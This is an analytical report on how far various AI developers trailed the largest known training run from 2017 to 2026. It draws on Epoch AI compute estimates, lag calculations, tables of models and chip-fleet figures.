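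The choice also affects the ranking at GPT-4's release. DeepMind's largest run was then Gopher, a language model from December 2021 trained with 6.3e23 FLOP. GPT-4 used 33 times as much compute, and DeepMind on its own was barely ahead of Meta. A month later, the merger reduced DeepMind's gap to less than a factor of 8 without any new training, because PaLM and Minerva now belonged to the same laboratory.

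There are reasons to count DeepMind and Google together and reasons to count them separately. Cottier and colleagues merged each company's national offices partly because companies make some decisions centrally, such as how to divide research budgets and cloud computing. That reasoning also favours combining DeepMind with Google when estimating how much compute a group could have obtained. Separate counts are better for judging which teams had experience of training at the largest scale. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of company growth combined the two throughout, so its figures for Google are not directly comparable with those in the 2023 study.

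The merger affected comparisons between countries. Rahman and colleagues classified DeepMind's models as British until April 2023 and as multinational after that. DeepMind had developed every model above 1e23 FLOP that they attributed to the United Kingdom alone.

### The gaps before and after GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues put the largest disclosed runs of Google, Meta and Baidu within a factor of 100 of GPT-4's training compute, but the individual gaps were much smaller. The table below shows these gaps, calculated from Epoch AI's current estimates, on the release dates of OPT-175B (Meta's largest model in 2022), GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

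| Developer | 2 May 2022 (record: PaLM) | 14 March 2023 (record: GPT-4) | 11 July 2023 (record: GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind before the merger | 1 (PaLM) | 7.8 (Minerva) | 2.9 (PaLM 2) |
| Baidu | 2.5 (ERNIE 3.0 Titan) | 21 (ERNIE 3.0 Titan) | 21 (ERNIE 3.0 Titan) |
| Meta | 5.8 (OPT-175B) | 38 (LLaMA-65B) | 38 (LLaMA-65B) |
| OpenAI | 7.4 (DALL·E 2) | 1 (GPT-4) | 1 (GPT-4) |
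| Anthropic | no estimate | no estimate | 5.4 (Claude 2) |

OpenAI's position changed most strikingly. In May 2022 its largest published run was an image generator, DALL·E 2, and it trailed Google by more than Meta did. Ten months later, its largest known run had grown about 60-fold and was almost eight times the size of Google's. Outsiders could not have predicted this lead from the gaps in May 2022, partly because they could only see runs that developers had already announced.

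Within two months, Google narrowed its gap to a factor of 3 with PaLM 2, which it released in May 2023 and trained with about 7e24 FLOP.

Baidu's gap widened from nothing to 21-fold in fifteen months, entirely because other developers trained larger models. In 2021, Baidu had scaled up from 2.2e22 FLOP for ERNIE 3.0 in July to 1.0e24 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December. It trained Titan with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, so the size of that run reflects what the two could do together. Baidu released newer models in June and October 2023, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for either. If one of them was larger than Titan, Baidu's true gap was smaller than the one in the table. Cottier and colleagues thought that Chinese companies might soon scale up further, but doubted whether compute alone would make up for other disadvantages, such as a possible shortage of talent.

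Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day that GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for that Claude model, so we don't know how far Anthropic trailed then. The first estimate for an Anthropic model is about 4e24 FLOP, for Claude 2, which came out two years after the company was founded. Cottier and colleagues ranked it as the third-largest training run known at the time, behind GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

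### Meta's sixfold gap

According to Cottier and colleagues, Meta consistently trailed the frontier, and its smallest gap was about sixfold, in May 2022. The current table confirms the sixfold figure. Meta released OPT-175B on 2 May 2022, when PaLM was a month old:

G = 2.5e24 / 4.3e23 = 5.8

The number of chips the two companies used differed by almost the same factor. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips and Meta trained OPT-175B on 1,024, though the chips were different types.

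On current estimates, Meta did come closer than sixfold to the record, contrary to the claim that it never had, and it once held the record itself. ResNeXt-101 32x48d, a Facebook image-recognition model, was the largest known training run when it came out in May 2018. The 2023 study did not count it as a lead because, on the older AlphaGo figures, it was more than 11 times smaller than the record. Meta's gap was also slightly under sixfold on two later occasions, at 5.2 in November 2019, after the release of the language model XLM-RoBERTa, and at 4.9 for less than three weeks in early 2023, between the releases of LLaMA-65B and GPT-4. The difference between 5 and 6 is much smaller than the error in the estimates, so it is still broadly true that a new Meta flagship typically used a fifth or a sixth of the record compute from late 2019 to early 2023.

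These are all low points, however, measured just after Meta had released a large model. On 1 May 2022, the day before OPT-175B came out, Meta's largest run was a language model trained with 3.4e22 FLOP, and its gap was 74-fold. When OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta's gap rose from 4.9-fold to 38-fold in a day. On most dates, Meta was well over six times behind.

Converting the sixfold gap into time gives two very different answers. The look-back lag asks when the record first reached 4.3e23 FLOP. Megatron-Turing NLG passed that level on 11 October 2021, so on 2 May 2022 Meta was a little under seven months behind. (If the doubtful figure for FLAN were right, it would be eight months.) The growth-implied lag, at Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year, is longer:

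growth-implied lag = ln(5.8) / ln(5) = 1.76 / 1.61 = 1.09 years, or about 13 months

With growth of 4x a year the result is 15 months, and with 6x it is 12. All of these are well above seven.

The two lags differ because the record had grown unevenly. It rose by only about a fifth between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021, then almost sevenfold over the next eight months, with PaLM. The growth-implied lag is based on a steady growth rate, at which a factor of 5.8 takes more than a year to build up, but most of it had built up since the previous autumn.

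The seven-month look-back lag is unreliable because it depends heavily on one uncertain number, Epoch AI's estimate of OPT-175B's compute. OPT-175B has the same number of parameters as GPT-3, and its estimated compute is only 1.4 times as high. If the two runs were really the same size, OPT-175B would have matched a record from May 2020, and Meta's look-back lag would be 23 months. The growth-implied lag would rise only from 13 months to 16. When records stay flat for a long time, a small error in a follower's compute can move its look-back lag by more than a year. The growth-implied lag is the steadier guide here, and "about a year behind" is a fair summary of Meta's position in May 2022.

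Both lags had grown by the release of GPT-4. LLaMA-65B, trained with 5.5e23 FLOP, was 17 months behind by the look-back lag and 27 months by the growth-implied lag.

### Did the followers grow faster than the leaders?

Cottier and colleagues compared each company's early training runs with its latest ones. The compute used in Google's largest run had grown about ten-million-fold in 11 years, and in OpenAI's and Meta's about a million-fold in six. The average compute of notable models grew about 4,000-fold in six years, or 4x a year. Because the leading companies' totals cover different periods, the table gives them as yearly rates, beside the rates that Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

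| Company | Growth found in 2023 | Same growth per year | Epoch AI's yearly estimate, to May 2024 | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 million-fold in 11 years | 4.3x | 4.9x (with DeepMind) | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| OpenAI | 1 million-fold in 6 years | 10x | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Meta | 1 million-fold in 6 years | 10x | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

The 2023 figures suggest that training compute grew more than twice as fast each year at OpenAI and Meta as at Google, but most of that difference disappears in Epoch AI's analysis. Part of the reason is that a comparison of first and last runs depends strongly on how small the first one was, and a company new to training models usually starts small. OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, took 1.8e19 FLOP. Growth from there to GPT-4 was more than a million-fold in under five years, or about 18x a year. But OpenAI had already used 6.0e20 FLOP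 in August 2017 to train a bot for the video game Dota 2. Measured from that run, growth to GPT-4 was 35,000-fold, or 6.5x a year.

Epoch AI instead fitted a trend to all the models that ranked among a company's ten largest when they came out, so the result depends much less on the first run. It also tried using only OpenAI's flagship GPT models and got 10.9x a year. It preferred the broader sample because the GPT estimate is based on five models and has a range of 4x to 63x.

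If training compute at all three companies really grew about 5x a year, the gaps between them would be stable over the long run, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this. Taken at face value, the estimates of 7.1x for Meta and 5.3x for OpenAI would mean that Meta's compute grew by about a third each year relative to OpenAI's. At that rate, the 38-fold gap at GPT-4's release would take more than twelve years to close. But the ranges overlap almost entirely, and the data are also consistent with a gap that widens every year. Epoch AI's result is best read as a failure to find a difference between the companies' growth rates, and even a fairly small difference would matter over a decade.

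A lab's gap can also swing widely from one year to the next even if it is stable over the long run. Meta's gap was about fivefold in November 2019, 74-fold in April 2022 and fivefold again in February 2023.

### How newcomers caught up

On current estimates, OpenAI's largest training run was 11 times smaller than the record in August 2017. It was about five times smaller in February 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and 1.6 times smaller that December, with the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five. GPT-3 set a new record in May 2020. From August 2017 to May 2020, the training compute of OpenAI's largest run grew more than 9x a year.

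It helped that the record itself was growing slowly. From GNMT in September 2016 to Megatron-BERT in September 2019, the largest known run only tripled. (On the older AlphaGo figures the record did not grow at all between late 2017 and 2020, though OpenAI then had more than a 160-fold gap to close.)

Epoch AI has a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before about 2018, researchers used far less compute than they could have obtained and could scale up quickly with small groups of chips. Runs beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which made growth harder. If this is right, it also explains why OpenAI could get close to the frontier on its own but needed a partner to go further.

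OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership in 2019, and Cottier and colleagues credit it with helping OpenAI to scale so fast. GPT-2, which OpenAI released earlier that year, took 1.9e21 FLOP to train. Fifteen months later, GPT-3 took 160 times as much, on 10,000 chips, and GPT-4 used about 25,000 chips. Microsoft's own largest run in this period, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 4,480 chips and about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, so a ranking by developer puts Microsoft far behind OpenAI despite their partnership.

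Newcomers could also build on published research, so Google's lead in research did not keep others with enough chips from training larger models. Cottier and colleagues counted how often the developers of the ten largest well-documented language models as of June 2023 had adopted particular technical innovations. These developers had used innovations from Google (not counting DeepMind) 55 times, from OpenAI 19 times and from Meta 13 times. The best-known example is the Transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI used for its GPT models. Cottier and colleagues warn that their choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary, but the difference between Google and the rest is large.

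Anthropic also had the advantage that many of its first employees came from OpenAI, which had set the record with GPT-3 the year before Anthropic was founded. Cottier and colleagues mention this background but don't test how much it helped. Epoch AI left Anthropic out of its company growth estimates because the firm was new and had released few models.

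## How has the gap changed since GPT-4?

GPT-4's large lead did not last. Epoch AI estimates that by October 2024, seven developers, including Meta and two Chinese companies, had completed a training run with at least half the compute of the largest one. In February 2025, xAI and OpenAI each released a model trained with seven to nine times as much compute as the previous record. As far as outsiders know, this left most of their rivals about ten times behind. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest run with a widely used estimate, so any gap quoted for 2026 compares a newer model with Grok 4.

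### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The table below tracks the record and the main followers. Most figures come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP. Brackets show where Epoch AI changed a figure in a later table, which covers models up to December 2025. Except for GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, the 2026 entries come from a third table, which Epoch AI updated to June 2026. The last column is the record at the time divided by the model's training compute. For a developer's largest run, this is the developer's gap factor.

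| Release | Model | Developer | FLOP | Confidence | Record ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1e25 | low-precision | record |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0e25 | low-precision | record |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8e25 | low-precision | 1.3 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6e25 (2.7e25) | low-precision (speculative) | 1.4 (1.9) |
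| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8e25 | high-precision | 1.3 |
| Aug 2024 | Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0e25 | high-precision | 1.7 |
| Oct 2024 | Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5e25 | high-precision | 2.0 |
| Feb 2025 | Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6e26 (3.5e26) | high-precision (likely) | record |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4e25 (3.8e26) | low-precision (likely) | 7.2 (record) |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (unfinished) | Meta | 5.2e25 | high-precision | 8.8 (7.3) |
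| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5e26 (no figure) | speculative | 3.1 |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0e26 | speculative | record |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6e25 | speculative | 7.6 |
| Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | no figure | – | unknown |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7e24 | likely | 52 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | no figure | – | unknown |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | no figure | – | unknown |

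Google retook the record nine months after GPT-4 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 2.4 times as much compute. No known run exceeded it for the next fourteen months, and the following labs caught up. Even xAI, founded in 2023, came within a factor of two with Grok-2. Given the usual errors in these estimates, none of the gaps in the 2024 rows can be distinguished from parity.

Grok-3 ended the standstill, with about 15 times the training compute of xAI's largest run six months earlier, or 12 times on the revised figure. The increase in the record was close to the long-run trend of 5x a year, which gives a factor of about 7 over the fourteen months between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3. Grok-3 used 7 times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the revised figure and 9 times as much on the original one.

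Epoch AI's revisions also changed who led. Its first estimate for GPT-4.5, based on test scores, was about a seventh of its estimate for Grok-3. The revised GPT-4.5 estimate is six times higher and slightly above the revised one for Grok-3, so by release date xAI held the record for ten days. By the date training finished, OpenAI may have reached this scale first, because it probably completed GPT-4.5 around September 2024 and held it back for months.

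The figures for Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 now lie within a factor of 1.5 of each other, and Grok 4's is the least certain. At ordinary utilisation, xAI's hardware would have produced less than the 5e26 FLOP usually cited for Grok 4, and possibly less than GPT-4.5's total. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had already reached 1e27 FLOP, but calls them dubious. The safest reading is that xAI and OpenAI shared the lead in 2025. If the 5e26 figure is right, record training compute grew 3.9x a year between March 2023 and July 2025, at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the long-run trend.

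### Meta catches up and falls back

Meta's gap swung more widely than that of any other large American developer. When Meta released Llama 2-70B in July 2023, a run of 8.1e23 FLOP, GPT-4 had used 26 times as much compute. Gemini 1.0 Ultra widened the gap to 62-fold that December. Llama 3-70B cut it to 6.3 in April 2024, close to Meta's best position of 2022, and on 23 July Llama 3.1 405B nearly closed it:

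G = 5.0e25 / 3.8e25 = 1.3

With Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest training run had grown 47-fold in a year, and it may have been the largest known run in the world until Grok-3. Anyone can calculate its training compute from published numbers, but Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra relies partly on test scores. If Google's run was a quarter smaller than that estimate, Meta's was larger.

Meta's lag in time depends on how it is measured. The growth-implied lag at 5x a year is ln(1.3) / ln(5) = 0.16 years, or about two months. The look-back lag is seven and a half months, because the record first reached 3.8e25 FLOP with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and had not risen since.

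The release of Grok-3 raised Meta's gap from 1.3x to 12x in a day (9x on the revised figure). Two months later, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, whose estimated training compute was only about a third higher than that of Llama 3.1 405B. This was about a ninth of Grok-3's compute on the original estimates, and a seventh of GPT-4.5's on the revised ones. Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI made the estimate, and it may never have reached the planned size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

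The Llama 4 models that Meta did release took far less compute. The larger run of the two was Scout, which activates 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.7e10 × 4.0e13 = 4.1e24 FLOP

Maverick, which has the same number of active parameters but was trained on less text, took 2.2e24 FLOP. If only released Llama 4 models count, Meta's gap was 112-fold against the original figure for Grok-3 and 122-fold against Grok 4.

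Those ratios are a poor guide to how large a run Meta could manage, since it had completed one nine times the size of Scout the year before. They mostly reflect a change of design, because the Llama 4 models use only a small part of their parameters on each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them. The new design was also more efficient. Maverick scores 132.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 127.8 for Llama 3.1 405B, with about a seventeenth of the compute. However, some of that gain came from a larger model. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, and the usual operation count leaves out the larger model's compute. For the period after Grok 4, a gap of 13 is the best-supported figure for Meta because it is based on a finished run. Counting Behemoth would reduce it to about 10.

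Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI lists it as available only through Meta's API and gives no compute figure, whereas Meta had published both the weights and the amount of training text for Llama 3.1 405B. Muse Spark's ECI score of 154.6 is well above Grok 4's 147.1, but developers now get so much from post-training that one can infer little about the size of the run from a score. Without Muse Spark, Meta's look-back lag reaches three years in December 2026, though much of that lag may be due to missing data.

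### Chinese runs from 2024 to 2026

Chinese developers also fell from near the record in late 2024 to far behind it a few months later. In the table below, the gaps for the first half of 2025 use the revised record of 3.8e26 FLOP.

| Release | Model | Developer | FLOP | Confidence | Record ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | GLM-4 | Z.ai | 1.2e25 | high-precision | 4.2 |
| Aug 2024 | GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | 3.6e25 | low-precision | 1.4 |
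| Oct 2024 | Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5e25 | high-precision | 2.0 |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.4e24 | confident | 15 |
| Apr 2025 | Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1e25 | high-precision | 35 |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8e24 | likely | 79 |
| Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5e25 | speculative | 33 |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8e24 | likely | 86 |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7e24 | likely | 52 |

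In the twofold gap for Doubao-pro, the Chinese compute figure is fairly reliable because Epoch AI calculated it from the model's parameters and training data. GLM-4-Plus appears to have come even closer, but Epoch AI inferred its compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on three Chinese models of known size, the estimates were 1.1 to 4.6 times the true values. An error in that range would put the true gap for GLM-4-Plus between 1.6-fold and 6.4-fold.

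In January 2025, just before Grok-3, Epoch AI concluded that Chinese models were scaling more slowly than the rest and stood about two years behind. This is compatible with Doubao-pro's twofold gap because the study fitted trends to the ten largest models on each side, and one unusually large run moves such a trend only a little. The direction of the difference in growth rates is more certain than its size. Epoch AI's main estimates were 2.9x a year for Chinese models and 4.8x for the rest, but it got 3.1x and 4.2x from only the largest model on each side, and 3.5x and 4.3x from another way of fitting the trends. At the last pair of rates, the gap takes more than three years to double, compared with about 16 months at the main rates.

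No Chinese run with a published estimate has come near the size of Grok-3. If Doubao-pro was the largest Chinese run, China trailed the record by a factor of 20 after Grok 4. That gap was ten times as large as in October 2024, but about the same as in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Baidu trailed by a factor of 21.

Epoch AI judged in an April 2026 essay that the training-compute gap between the United States and China has grown, though not dramatically. It warned that the largest models on either side are not always the best, and that Grok-3, Grok 4 and probably Doubao-pro performed poorly for their size. If those three used compute poorly, the gap between them is a weak guide to how much compute the two countries' better models used. For instance, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4e24 FLOP, against a speculative 4e25 for OpenAI's o1, the model it came closest to rivalling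 at the time. That tenfold gap is half the gap between the record runs.

The newer Chinese models with public weights used relatively little training compute mainly because they activate few parameters, not because they were trained on less text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on each token, so its estimated training compute of 4.8e24 FLOP implies about 36 trillion tokens of training text. That is more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, although Qwen3-235B took only an eighth of the compute to train.

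DeepSeek's largest run grew 2.9-fold in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.2x a year. That is slower than the trend for Chinese models as a group, and less than half the long-run rate for the frontier. V4-Pro used less than half of GPT-4's compute more than three years after GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was the first model to exceed V4-Pro's 9.7e24 FLOP, so V4-Pro's look-back lag is 37 months. Its growth-implied lag is shorter, at ln(52) / ln(5) = 2.5 years. That estimate is probably too low because, unlike the look-back lag, it assumes that Grok 4 still held the record in April 2026.

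eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put American labs' computing resources at 10 to 100 times those of Chinese labs. He was talking about resources in general, but every gap in the table since December 2024 also falls within that range.

Baidu's position is the hardest to judge. It matched the record in December 2021, but none of its models is among the 33 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Baidu later dropped its commitment to closed models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Weights reveal how many parameters a model has, but calculating training compute also requires the number of training tokens. Measured from ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu would now be 500-fold behind, which is not credible because it has released several newer generations of models since. Data on other Chinese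 developers is also incomplete. Epoch AI's June 2026 table has no compute estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and both score higher on the ECI than the same developers' models in the table above.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

In the summer of 2025, xAI had the largest training run, but OpenAI had the most capable model. xAI's Grok 4 scored about the same on the ECI as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. GPT-5, released in August, scored higher than Grok 4 and, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, used less than a seventh of its compute. The score gap was wider between OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 scored only 137, although GPT-4.5 had used nearly six times as much compute.

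Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in where extra compute was most useful. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training was a small part of the total, tripling it took very little extra compute.

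Epoch AI illustrates the saving with hypothetical figures. In its example, a model like GPT-4.5 needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve equal performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. In a footnote, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for Grok 4.

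The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but applying them to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced a still better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to do this. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and specially prepared tasks. Each experiment takes longer on a large model, because the model has to generate its answers before the training program can score them. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

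Chips were also scarce. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the last, which would have put GPT-5 at roughly 1e27 FLOP or above. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI would have had to set aside around half its chips for three months while also serving users and running experiments, an idea he called "pretty irresponsible". He also calculated that a hundredfold increase every two years would require a lab's computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic.

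Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's gap factor in August 2025 was only 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was still its largest run. Measured by its flagship models alone, OpenAI would have fallen from level with the record to almost eightfold behind it.

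The same shift affected other labs. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If compute had grown by 5x a year, the rate long associated with the largest runs, it would have increased more than 50-fold. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would no longer be cheap within about a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

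### The missing figures for 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives it the highest ECI score of any model, 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best clue to the size of the run is its hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the run "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar number and said the chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation.

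The hardware formula also needs a duration and a utilisation rate, and neither man gave one. A chip of this kind performs up to about 2.5e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the cluster would do

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 = 1e20 FLOP per second

At that speed the run would pass Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP after 58 days and reach 1e27 after 116. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 both took at least 90 days, so Astra was probably a larger run than Grok 4. This isn't certain, because reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently. At 10% utilisation throughout, the cluster would need 231 days to match Grok 4. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026.

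Even less is public about the other leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's June table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta. The table's confidence labels can mislead, since Claude Fable 5 is labeled "Confident" even though its compute field is empty. Google's largest run with an estimate is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023. That estimate is a tenth of Grok 4's, but there is no good reason to think that Google trained nothing larger in the following three years.

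The hardware for much larger runs existed. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A single run using the whole site for that long would total about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4's training run. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice the Atlanta site's computing capacity by the end of 2026. A lab with access to such a site may still decide that experiments or paying customers are a better use of it than one giant run, as OpenAI did in 2025.

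Forecasts made in 2025 differed widely on how fast the record would rise. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would take it to about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. With the chip shortage in mind, You told Transformer in late 2025 that he expected no new run of even 1e27 FLOP until 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question on whether anyone will reach that level before June 2027. Astra may already have reached it, if it trained for four months or more at good utilisation.

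Extrapolating from its database, Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. In its later tables, it kept estimates above that level for only three models: Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The 2025 slowdown explains part of the shortfall, and secrecy probably explains much of the rest.

One informal online estimate puts the pre-training of a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3e27 FLOP. It starts from the largest model that current server racks can run at a useful speed, then assumes what share of the parameters is active and how much text the model was trained on. A run of that size would have been feasible, but the estimate uses no figures from Anthropic, so it cannot show that the run took place.

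Because the leader's compute is uncertain, so is the gap for every follower, even those that publish everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute is fairly well known, but it trails by a factor of 52 if Grok 4 is still the largest training run, about 130 if the informal figure is right, and about 500 if the record kept growing 5x a year until December 2026.

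## Do the labs with the largest runs also have the most computing power?

As far as outsiders can tell, the lab with the largest training run does not have the most computing power. xAI trained the largest known run, but at the end of 2025 it had less computing power than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta's AI lab. OpenAI, probably the best equipped of the five, had nearly three times as much as xAI.

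These comparisons concern total compute capacity, meaning all the chips a developer uses for research, training and serving models. Total capacity is harder to hide than the size of one run, because large data centers draw hundreds of megawatts and companies that offer shares to the public have to publish what they spend.

### What the rest of the chips do

Developers use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for work other than final training runs, such as running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data and training models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of R&D compute in 2024, but the estimate covered only OpenAI. Denain and Wu could test whether this also held at other developers after January 2026, when two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed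 their R&D compute spending.

The analysis compares twelve months of each company's spending with the models it released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's compute before releasing the model. It estimates the cost of the final runs by converting each model's training compute into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilisation rates. The last column below is the product of the first two.

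| Company and spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 to Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, Jul 2024 to Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax 15-fold on final runs but 35-fold on all R&D compute, so comparing only final runs understates the gap by more than half. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower might spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs because it can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' models, and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models for distillation. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are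 too few to show whether the explanation holds generally.

The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models' training costs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes research on those models. Z.ai's spending figure covers only what it paid outside computing providers, so counting its own hardware would raise the total and might change the share.

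All three figures are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Labs waste more of their chip time in experiments than in final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending. But even if final runs got twice as many operations per dollar as experiments, their share of operations would be only about 18% at OpenAI and 37% at MiniMax.

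Serving users takes up much of the remaining compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute.

Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill went to training, research and internal use of its models. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them. It also says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low share spent on serving them partly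 reflects a shortage of chips.

### Five fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI measures chip fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100e because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). The table lists Epoch AI's estimates alongside each lab's largest training run with a published compute figure. SpaceX has acquired xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

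| Lab | H100e, Dec 2024 | H100e, Dec 2025 | 90% interval, Dec 2025 | Largest run with an estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 3.8e26 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 5.0e25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.5e26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.8e25 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
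| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 5.0e26 (Grok 4) |

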